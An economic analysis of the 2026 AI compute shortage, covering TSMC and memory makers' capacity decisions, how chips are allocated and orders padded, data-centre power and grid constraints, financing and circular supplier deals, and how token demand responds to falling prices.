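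Wei's second reason for July's increase was the rising price of chipmaking tools, so some of the extra money buys no extra capacity. The budget also doesn't show which percentile TSMC has in mind, because TSMC might have spent more if toolmakers and builders had been able to work faster. Wei said in April that the company was bringing forward all the equipment it could. Analysts expect another large increase in 2027. 张 gives forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion across the institutions Bloomberg surveyed.

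### Why memory makers are wary of high prices

For memory makers, the rule's target depends heavily on the price they expect. At the 86% gross margin that Wei envied, *Cu* is 86 and *Co* is 14, so a memory maker should build for the 86th percentile of demand and would rarely run short. But a factory started now will sell its chips at the prices of around 2029. Suppose memory prices have risen fivefold and then fall back to where they started. Output that sells for $100 today would sell for $20 and still cost $14 to make, so *Cu* would be only 6 and the target would drop to the 30th percentile.

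SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell close substitutes, so if all three expand at once, the price falls for all of them. Each has to guess what the other two will do. They also remember the last glut, in which Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year.

Micron seemed cautious in December 2025. It raised its capital budget for the financial year by just 11%, from $18 billion to $20 billion, even though it couldn't meet demand from several key customers. A lack of finished factory space probably also limited the increase. Long contracts make expansion less risky by fixing sales before a factory opens, which would explain why Samsung has reportedly committed most of its memory capacity until 2031.

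### Did TSMC under-invest?

TSMC's past spending is its critics' best evidence. It invested $101 billion over the three years to 2025, according to the April call. Of that, $40.9 billion was for 2025, which leaves an average of about $30 billion a year for 2023 and 2024, less than the roughly $36 billion it spent in 2022. Factories started in 2023 and 2024, the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, would be adding to the wafer supply now.

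Analysts have put milder versions of the charge to Wei. On the July call JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan suggested that a long shortage was bad for the market leader itself. In April he had asked whether tight capacity was the main reason some customers were taking business to competitors. Wei answered that TSMC was building new factories but that there were "no shortcuts".

That explains why TSMC can't fix the shortage quickly, but not why its spending was low in 2023 and 2024. The low spending would have looked much more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because phone and PC sales were weak in 2023 and AI was still a small part of the business. Even in 2025, AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

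TSMC could choose well for itself and still build too little for everyone else, because it pays for an idle factory while its customers and their customers bear most of the cost of a shortage. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than twice TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter, so a missing wafer costs Nvidia far more than it costs TSMC.

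If customers of the earlier supplier, with *Cu* = 1 and *Co* = 3, lose another 5 on every missing unit, the whole chain loses 6. The best capacity for the chain is then at 6 / (6 + 3), the 67th percentile of demand, but the supplier would still choose the 25th. If the customers agreed to cover 2.5 of the 3 lost on each idle unit, the supplier's *Co* would fall to 0.5, and it would choose the 67th percentile on its own.

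Nvidia has rapidly taken on more of this kind of risk. Its supply-related commitments stood at $50.3 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to the finance chief's commentary carried by Boardroom Alpha. By August 2026 it had committed $279 billion for supply and capacity, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. By November the figure was $390 billion, or $540 billion including commitments to customers, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's supply commitments are now more than three times its quarterly revenue, up from a little less than one quarter's revenue a year earlier.

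Nvidia's purchase commitments mean that it would bear some of its suppliers' losses if AI demand fell, so the suppliers have less reason to hold back on expanding. It is unclear how much of this protection reaches TSMC, because the commitments also cover memory and other parts. How much the commitments protect a supplier also depends on what Nvidia would owe for cancelling.

### Why suppliers don't auction scarce chips

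TSMC could end the queue for wafers by auctioning them, which would raise the price until demand matched supply. It could probably charge much more than it does. It holds back mainly because its customers have to commit so early. They start working with TSMC at least two to three years before production, and a design made for one TSMC process can't simply move to Samsung or Intel. If chip designers expected TSMC to auction wafers every quarter, they wouldn't know what their own products would cost, and they would have a strong reason to prepare a second supplier. Auctions might bring in a great deal of money for a year or two and then lose TSMC customers for a decade. Wei calls technology, manufacturing and customer trust the three foundations of the business, and he said in July that he didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market.

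An auction would also be awkward to run. A winning bidder can't use 3nm wafers without a finished 3nm chip design, and an accelerator maker also needs matching memory and packaging. The supplier could auction only the capacity it hasn't already promised to customers who paid in advance or signed multi-year contracts.

Politics probably also discourages TSMC from raising prices sharply, though the evidence is circumstantial. TSMC makes most of its advanced AI processors for American companies. It plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona and relies on federal, state and city governments for support and permits. Suddenly multiplying its prices would draw the attention of governments whose goodwill it needs.

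TSMC raises prices gradually. On the January call, Simpson estimated that its average wafer price had risen by about 20% in each of the past two years, partly because customers were moving to newer, more expensive processes. Wendell Huang replied that in recent years price increases had only just covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. Supply-chain sources cited in Chen (2026), *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, thought TSMC asserted its bargaining power more openly on the October call than it had before.

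Later that month Tom's Hardware relayed a TrendForce report that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. Even the full increase would do little to shorten the queue, because an accelerator maker is unlikely to give up its place over an extra cost of about 1% of sales. TSMC expected advanced packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of its 2026 revenue. At 13%, that is about $23 billion, so a 20% rise on all of it would cost customers about $4.6 billion a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone is running at more than $400 billion a year.

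*AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that some smaller suppliers, including packaging firms and foundries making older types of chip, were also charging more. It added that some chip designers couldn't get the capacity to fill their orders.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

TSMC doesn't publish what each customer gets. In April Wei said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites". In July he said it was working with customers to allocate wafers and to balance the output of central processors, GPUs and other accelerators. TSMC also checks the sites, buildings and racks at AI data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. Even without favourites, these practices help companies that have a finished design, a reliable forecast and a powered building ready for the chips, because they are much easier to supply than companies that have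 only money.

Everything more specific comes from press reports and analysts. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Apple's orders are mostly for phone and computer processors, which compete with accelerators for wafers but much less for CoWoS. The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast in mid-2025, now well over a year ago, that Nvidia would take about 60% of CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom (Google's main partner on TPUs) about 15%, and AMD about 11%.

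Morgan Stanley now expects demand for processors that run AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS packaging in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share, Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. Nvidia could still get more capacity than before. If total CoWoS capacity grew from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month and Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 50%, its allocation would rise from 78,000 wafers a month to 100,000.

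### Why a cloud company's own chip is still in the queue

Amazon and Google design their own accelerators partly to depend less on Nvidia. But TSMC makes the Trainium chips designed by Amazon's Annapurna Labs, and Google's TPUs are also made there, through Broadcom and MediaTek. Both need the same kinds of wafer, memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips. Chen reported in September that Amazon had sent more AI chip designs to TSMC and that Annapurna had received more 3nm capacity. 3nm capacity was already short, so those wafers were no longer available to other customers.

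A custom chip still lets its owner avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin and gives it a claim on TSMC's capacity that doesn't depend on how Nvidia divides its GPUs. If the chip suits the owner's work particularly well, each wafer also yields more useful computing. But if TSMC can package 1,000 accelerators and Amazon's share rises from 100 to 200, the other customers get 800 instead of 900. In January Wei said that cloud companies, which mostly deal with TSMC through chip designers, were also asking it directly for capacity.

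Only more factories can increase the total supply of chips, and one large buyer wants to build its own through Elon Musk's Terafab project. Wei expects Terafab to face the same long build-up as any other chip factory. According to 张, he said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC operated the plant.

### How Nvidia divides its GPUs

Nvidia, like TSMC, does not publish how much each customer gets. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly and saw no point in allocating chips to a data centre that wasn't ready. Personal appeals also seem to have played some part. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said later that year that he and Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner, which such wealthy buyers would not have needed to do if Nvidia sold to the highest bidder.

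Supplying the readiest buyers first makes sense because accelerators are of no use until they are installed. But it favours companies that already have power and buildings, which Nvidia can help buyers get. GfxSpeak reports that by August 2026 Nvidia had signed $29 billion of cloud agreements, taken on data-centre leases and made equity investments. It had also offered credit support for AI clouds, including up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help neoclouds because, unlike Amazon and Google, they don't design competing chips. The buyers it finances are more likely to be ready when the chips arrive, though none of this proves that Nvidia gives neoclouds more GPUs than they would otherwise get.

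### Order inflation

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two buyers each need 60 units, but the supplier has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders.

| | A orders | B orders | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order what they need | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A pads its order | 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Both pad their orders | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |

Padding works for A until B does it too. Both are then back where they started, but the supplier has orders for 180 units when the buyers need only 120, so a shortage of 20 units looks like 80. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, 1997) shows that when buyers expect a possible shortage and the supplier allocates in proportion to orders, buyers order more than they would if supply were certain. The paper lists this as one of four causes of the bullwhip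 effect, in which orders swing more widely the further they are from the final customer.

Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere showed in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) that equal sharing can make buyers order honestly. Each buyer gets up to an equal share, and whatever a small buyer doesn't want goes to the others. In the example, A and B get 50 each whether they order 60 or 90, so neither gains by exaggerating. But equal sharing ignores how much a buyer could do with extra units, and Cachon and Lariviere proved that no rule that makes buyers honest can maximise their total profit. At TSMC, equal sharing would mean offering a start-up as many wafers as Nvidia before anyone got more. They also found that a rule open to gaming can lead the supplier to build more capacity, so buyers aren't always better off under a rule that makes them honest.

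TSMC checks what its customers say they need. In July Wei told investors that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." The company talks to the chip designers and then to the cloud companies that buy from them. By October it was also sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres, and Wei said the findings were good.

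Wei's remark is the best evidence of inflated demand in 2026. Demand can be inflated even when every company forecasts honestly. If a cloud company plans to install 100 accelerators, but Nvidia expects to sell it 70, AMD expects to sell it 20 and the partner on its custom chip expects to sell it 30, TSMC will receive forecasts for 120. An AI lab that asks three cloud companies for the same capacity could cause similar double counting further down the chain.

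Nvidia's $390 billion of binding commitments suggest that it expects to use what it has ordered, because buyers pad orders most when they can cancel for free. But Nvidia could also benefit from reserving more than it needs, because AMD and Google can't use the capacity it reserves.

There is almost certainly a real shortage of advanced chips, since TSMC has looked for idle data centres and says its customers are well prepared. The size of the shortage is less certain. In July Deutsche Bank's Robert Sanders said analysts were assuming that demand for TSMC's most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei said only that it was "very big". TSMC's inspectors can confirm that a data centre has power and room for the racks, but not that enough people will pay to use the chips.

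## Power, buildings and finance: turning chips into working capacity

A rack of accelerators needs electricity, cooling and a connection to the other racks before it can be used. By 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and water carries most of it out of the building. Fortune (2026) reports that the racks are too heavy for the raised floors of older data centres, so they stand on concrete slabs. Optical cables link the racks so that they can all work on one model. OpenAI says the cable at its site in Abilene, Texas, could circle the Earth 16 times.

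Electricity arrives at the data centre at high voltage, and transformers step it down for the equipment inside. AI work strains this equipment because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. The IEA says the load can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

### How long each part takes

| What the site needs | Typical wait |
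|---|---|
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbines, for a site that makes its own power | about 5 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Construction, up to the first gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of work |
| Fitting out, racks and networking | about 5 months after the roof is finished |

The first three waits are IEA estimates from 2026, and *The IEA Weighs in* summarises the ones for turbines and transformers. The construction range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which tracked 13 large American sites through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building is working five months after its roof is finished, but sets a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. The Information has reported delays in installing water cooling and in getting installed chips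 running.

A developer can order transformers while the grid company is still studying the connection, so the opening date depends on the longest wait rather than the total of all the waits. The longest wait is often for the grid connection, because the grid company has to check whether its network can carry the new load and may have to build lines or substations first.

Speculative applications slow grid connections. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from about 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The whole state has never used more than about 85 gigawatts at once. Developers will build much less than they have requested. Some apply in several places but build in only one, much as chip buyers pad their orders when they expect rationing. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity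 planned worldwide by 2030.

### Getting round the grid queue

Even so, the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Builders do this mainly by generating their own power or taking over a site that already has a grid connection.

On-site generation usually runs on gas. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the American pipeline of such projects at 47 gigawatts, but the IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because it has to handle breakdowns and sudden swings without the grid.

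Developers also have to queue for gas turbines. Orders rose 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are wary of adding much capacity, for the same reason that TSMC is wary of building more factories. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. It doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for the industry as a whole, but a developer that already has a place in the turbine queue can still save years.

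Leasing lets an AI company use a grid connection that someone else applied for long ago. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites that the neocloud Fluidstack is leasing to house Anthropic's chips, with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power between them. Three of the five are being developed by TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, bitcoin miners that secured large power supplies for their own machines. Working with several developers also means the sites can be built at the same time.

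Modular construction shortens building work because factories assemble power and cooling units while crews prepare the ground. The operator also opens one building at a time. At Abilene, two buildings were probably running by September 2025 while construction continued around them. Some grid companies can also connect a site sooner if it agrees to cut demand or switch to batteries when the network is strained.

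### Whether chips or sites are the tighter limit

In late 2025 Microsoft was short of sites. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed the problem with Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Brad Gerstner in the BG2 podcast episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said the problem was a lack of "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready but no servers, and "not a supply issue of chips". As a result, he said, Microsoft could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. This is strong evidence about Microsoft, since few chief executives volunteer that they have bought equipment they can't use, but much weaker evidence about companies that had planned their sites differently.

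Chips became harder to get during 2026. The IEA says a shortage of HBM developed over about six months and should last until at least the end of 2027. TSMC said in January that its wafers were a tighter limit than power, and by July its packaging was holding customers back. Buyers were asking TSMC for more chips in October, when its own inspectors reported that American data centres were ready for them. If sites were the main limit everywhere, accelerators would be piling up in warehouses and buyers would be asking TSMC to slow down.

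The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel goes further and expects no serious power problem in the United States. He thinks the country can add 20 gigawatts a year through gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades, while memory and processors run short, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. The IEA, by contrast, sees bottlenecks in both energy and chips, so despite record spending it has kept its central forecast for data-centre electricity use in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025.

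Sites can still delay new capacity, as Microsoft's latest quarter shows. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that late third-party deliveries, which Amy Hood described in October, held capital expenditure to $45.2 billion. Late landlords can lower this figure because Microsoft's headline capital expenditure has included finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft records a lease's full value when it begins, so a building that opens in October instead of September moves billions of dollars into the next quarter. Hood expected more than $50 billion in that quarter, which fits a delay better than a cancellation. But a landlord can be late because its own GPUs haven't arrived, so late chips may also have contributed.

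Chips are probably the tighter limit for the industry in late 2026, though sites still limit some companies in some places. Sites could become the tighter limit in 2027. Analysts estimated in early 2026 that HBM production could support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. The press figure for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 implies about 34 gigawatts on the same basis. Either would be a lot to house in one year, since all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed only about 30 gigawatts, including cooling. If memory output rises to match packaging, more companies could lack sites for their chips, as Microsoft did in 2025.

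### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, with $30 billion going to IT hardware and $14 billion to everything else. A gigawatt of total facility power costs closer to $30 billion, since part of it runs the cooling, which leaves less for servers. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a more detailed split of the rest by analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm. Applying their percentages to Epoch AI's total gives a rough breakdown.

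| Part | Cost per gigawatt of server power |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion |
| Generators, turbines, transformers and backup power | about $6.6 billion |
| Cooling | about $1.8 billion |
| Building, land, labour and other equipment | about $5.6 billion |

Transformers make up only about 5% of the cost by Bernstein's reckoning, but without them the other 95% sits idle.

Foxconn's newer estimate, from June 2026, is slightly higher, at up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Of that, $32 billion is for 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, and about $15 billion is for everything else. Foxconn sells the racks, so it has an interest in how buyers see their cost, but its split is almost the same as Epoch AI's.

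### Why idle chips cost more than idle buildings

Chips cost about twice as much as the rest of the site and wear out, or fall behind newer models, several times faster. To compare the two, accountants spread each purchase over its useful life. If *r* is the annual cost of capital and *n* is the life in years, the yearly charge for each dollar spent is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

At an 8% cost of capital, an asset that lasts five years costs about 25 cents a year per dollar of purchase price, and one that lasts 20 years costs about 10 cents. Epoch AI's 2026 cost model uses 24 cents for servers and networking and 13 cents for buildings.

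| | Purchase cost | Yearly charge | Cost of one idle week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion | $7.2 billion | $138 million |
| Building, power and cooling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | $35 million |

Leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for lack of a building costs about four times as much as leaving the building empty for lack of chips (7.2 versus 1.8). In both cases the owner also loses the income from a working site. Under the newsvendor rule, these losses mean that a company unsure how many chips it will receive should prepare sites for the 80th percentile of deliveries and expect to have empty buildings most of the time. A company with many sites can take more risk, because it can send chips to whichever building is ready.

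Developers put up with expensive on-site power because delays leave costly chips idle. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a year of electricity for a gigawatt of servers costs about $0.6 billion, roughly the same as leaving the chips idle for a month. Paying double for electricity all year would therefore be worthwhile if it brought the opening forward by more than a month.

The answer depends heavily on how long chips stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year in total, including electricity and upkeep. (This is less than the table's two charges combined because the model uses newer prices.) The total would be about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted only three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

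### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the largest cloud companies paid for most of this from the cash their businesses generate, but that cash is no longer enough. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, a company that spends half of its operating cash on data centres would be spending all of it in a little over two years. For the five companies combined, the trend lines for capital spending and operating cash flow crossed around the third quarter of 2026.

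Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had already fallen to $1.2 billion over the 12 months to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. Meta's turned negative in the latest quarter, Herrera reports, which was about a year earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied. Hood expects Microsoft's to stay positive through the financial year ending in June 2027. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its calculation, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years, even though the companies pay for it upfront.

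They have responded by raising outside money. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, new shares and large leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, The Decoder reported. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings. A lease has a similar effect to borrowing, because the landlord raises the construction money and the cloud company promises years of rent instead of paying up front.

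Neoclouds depend much more on debt because they have no large older business to supply cash. They typically borrow against their GPUs and their customers' contracts. In 2023, for example, CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral. Lenders scrutinize the customers because, if one leaves, a three-year-old GPU may not sell for enough to repay the loan.

Suppliers can make such loans cheaper by guaranteeing them. In Epoch AI's case study, a company set up for the deal uses $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

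| Debt | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion, repaid ahead of the last group | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| $24 billion, repaid ahead of the last group | 5.75% | yes |
| $4.5 billion, repaid last | 8.5% | no |

The last two rates differ by 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the lenders charging 5.75% are also repaid sooner.

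The five sites for these and other Anthropic chips have separate loans totaling about $15.2 billion, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. That is $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt, or about three-quarters of Epoch AI's $14 billion figure for everything except IT hardware. Even with Google's support, the lenders wanted 7.75% interest at one site, TeraWulf's Lake Mariner. Epoch AI suggests they were worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's promise.

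### Circular deals

Chipmakers and clouds also invest in companies that buy from them. Nvidia owns stakes in AI labs and neoclouds, Microsoft part-owns OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Critics say this inflates demand. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends it on cloud compute, and the cloud spends it on the chipmaker's accelerators. The cloud and the chipmaker each report $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid anything. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when those customers failed.

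Defenders reply that the chips are real, that people use them, and that most of the money comes from sources other than the suppliers. The Anthropic financing supports the last point, because outside investors supplied the cash and Broadcom provided only a guarantee. Anthropic's customers have also spent far more than anyone could attribute to its suppliers. Epoch AI's figures show its annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. That revenue can pay for a good deal of compute without recycled investment.

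The critics are still right that supplier support raises demand at the margin. It lets a young company order more chips than it could by borrowing on its own credit, and those orders make other buyers wait longer. Only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion, or 13%, came from lenders who did without Broadcom's guarantee, so the deal is weak evidence of how much they would lend if suppliers stopped helping. The support also concentrates losses, because Broadcom would have to pay up to a reported $29 billion if Anthropic could not. That would most likely happen when demand for AI was weak and Broadcom's own sales were falling.

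Regulators worry more about this concentration than about inflated sales figures. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also said AI investment was supporting global growth.

The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Its list of hyperscalers includes Oracle and SpaceX alongside Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). Much of the $4 trillion would fall due over many years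 and buy chips and buildings, and the guarantees would cost nothing unless another company failed to pay, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

For now, late deliveries are slowing the largest builders more than finance is. Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and late deliveries held down Microsoft's spending that quarter. Finance limits smaller developers more, because they pay higher interest and often need a larger company's guarantee to borrow.

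## Why demand outruns each increase in supply

Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Yet renting an H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022, cost more in spring 2026 than in the previous autumn. Old hardware doesn't normally get more expensive while supply more than triples every year, so demand must have grown even faster, at least during those months.

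### What the compute is for

A lab never has enough accelerators for training, because a larger run generally produces a better model and its rivals are planning larger runs too. In practice, money or the number of chips available in one place limits the size of a run.

Research experiments are smaller runs that test an idea before a lab risks a full training run on it. Researchers usually have more ideas than compute, so experiments tend to fill whatever capacity is left. The number of researchers used to limit this demand, but models can now run experiments themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* describes how its Sol model designed and ran hundreds of them, within a process that people led, to make the company's models generate tokens more efficiently. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

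Each user request takes little compute, but requests bunch up during working hours, so a provider needs enough chips for the busiest hour. People's time also limits the total number of requests, since someone has to type each question and read the answer.

Agents largely remove that limit. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, calling other software and checking the results, sometimes for hours. One person can start ten of them and leave them running. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that an agent was involved in one in three pull requests (proposed code changes) on its GitHub service.

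Serving users and running agents are both inference, which accounts for the larger part of AWS's AI revenue. But that revenue excludes the compute Amazon uses itself, so it is weak evidence of how the labs and cloud companies divide their own chips.

### Why each task takes more compute

A model uses roughly the same amount of compute for each token it writes, so longer outputs take more compute. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model writes 2,700 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it generates ten times as many tokens as the answer alone.

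Agents add a second cost, because they have to keep track of what they have done. Suppose an agent takes *n* steps, each step adds *t* tokens to its record, and the model reads the whole record at every step. It then reads

t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads about 5 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Providers avoid most of this work by storing the results of earlier reading, which is why they charge much less for stored tokens. But the stored results take up accelerator memory, which is also scarce.

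Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* estimates the increase at 10 to 100 times as much compute for the same user, but does not explain the estimate. That range is plausible for someone who uses agents all day. A person who reads 50 answers of 500 tokens each uses 25,000 tokens. An agent that runs for eight hours, waiting for other software half the time and writing 50 tokens a second the other half, writes 720,000 tokens, or about 29 times as many.

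Usage figures from 2026 also show rapid growth. Ojha reports that OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, went from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in around five months. The number of customers using Microsoft's Foundry platform at a rate of a trillion tokens a year quadrupled in the year to July.

### When better efficiency increases total use

More efficient models and software let each chip do more work, but whether this ends the shortage depends on how much more work people want done when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage increase in use that follows a 1% fall in price.

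Suppose the compute and the cost needed for each task both fall by a factor of *k*, and *e* is constant. Then

number of tasks is multiplied by k^e

total compute is multiplied by k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

When each task needs less compute, total compute falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if *e* is above 1. The second case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

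The table uses *k* = 6, which is close to the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates. That estimate is only a stand-in here because it covers the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, not the cost of running a finished model.

| After a sixfold fall in cost per task | e = 0.8 | e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
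| Number of tasks | × 4.2 | × 10.3 |
| Total compute wanted | × 0.70 | × 1.71 |
| Rent per chip-hour, if the number of chips is fixed | down 36% | up 51% |
| Other growth in demand needed to use 3.3 times the compute | × 4.7 | × 1.9 |

In the third row, the number of chips is fixed, so the rent changes instead of total compute, by a factor of k^((e − 1)/e). The existing chips do six times as many tasks in either case, but their owners earn more per hour only if *e* is above 1.

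The last row includes growth in demand from causes other than falling prices, such as new users or a switch from chatbots to agents. Even at *e* = 0.8, demand would keep up with a 3.3-fold increase in supply if these causes multiplied demand by 4.7.

The formula also assumes that everyone who will pay the going price is already getting compute. If customers are waiting, a provider can sell the capacity freed by efficiency gains without cutting its price. Microsoft's Amy Hood described this in July, when she said that efficiency gains across the company's chips "are quickly monetized" within the quarter.

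### Estimates of the elasticity

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful estimate of how token use responds to price. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often serve the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could compare prices while holding model quality constant. A provider that cut its price by 1% relative to the others sold about 1.11% more tokens.

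The standard error is 0.22, so the plausible range is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes both columns of the table. The elasticity of the whole market should be lower than 1.11, because some of a cheaper provider's extra customers came from other providers. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. Some of them work for Microsoft or Amazon, which would benefit if the paradox held.

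Other estimates are similar. Lisk (2026) estimates an average elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi) puts it at almost exactly one and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in a model's token use. All three estimates use data from OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy, so they don't independently confirm one another.

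OpenAI's discounts on two new models, Terra and Luna, in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of how demand responds to price. For most of the period, Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Taken at face value, these figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But the discounts mostly moved demand from one model to another. About three-quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other labs. OpenAI's share of all tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4% while its volume nearly doubled, which implies that total use on OpenRouter grew by only about a tenth.

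Elasticity may be higher over several years, because companies take time to find uses for cheaper AI and build products around it. Demirer and colleagues leave this open. They also found that the price of GPT-4-level ability had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025 because customers were moving to better models instead of keeping the savings.

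The short-run elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably below one, and the Jevons paradox is a weak explanation for the shortage of 2026. New users, better models and agents explain it better, because they increase demand even when prices don't fall.

### Installed compute compared with use

| Measure | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute | tripled during 2025 | 3 times |
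| OpenAI's compute | 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025 | 4.4 times |
| Tokens through OpenAI's API | 6 billion to 15 billion a minute in about five months | 9 times, if it continued |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which also estimates that the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024. The second is Epoch AI's conversion of the power figures OpenAI has disclosed.

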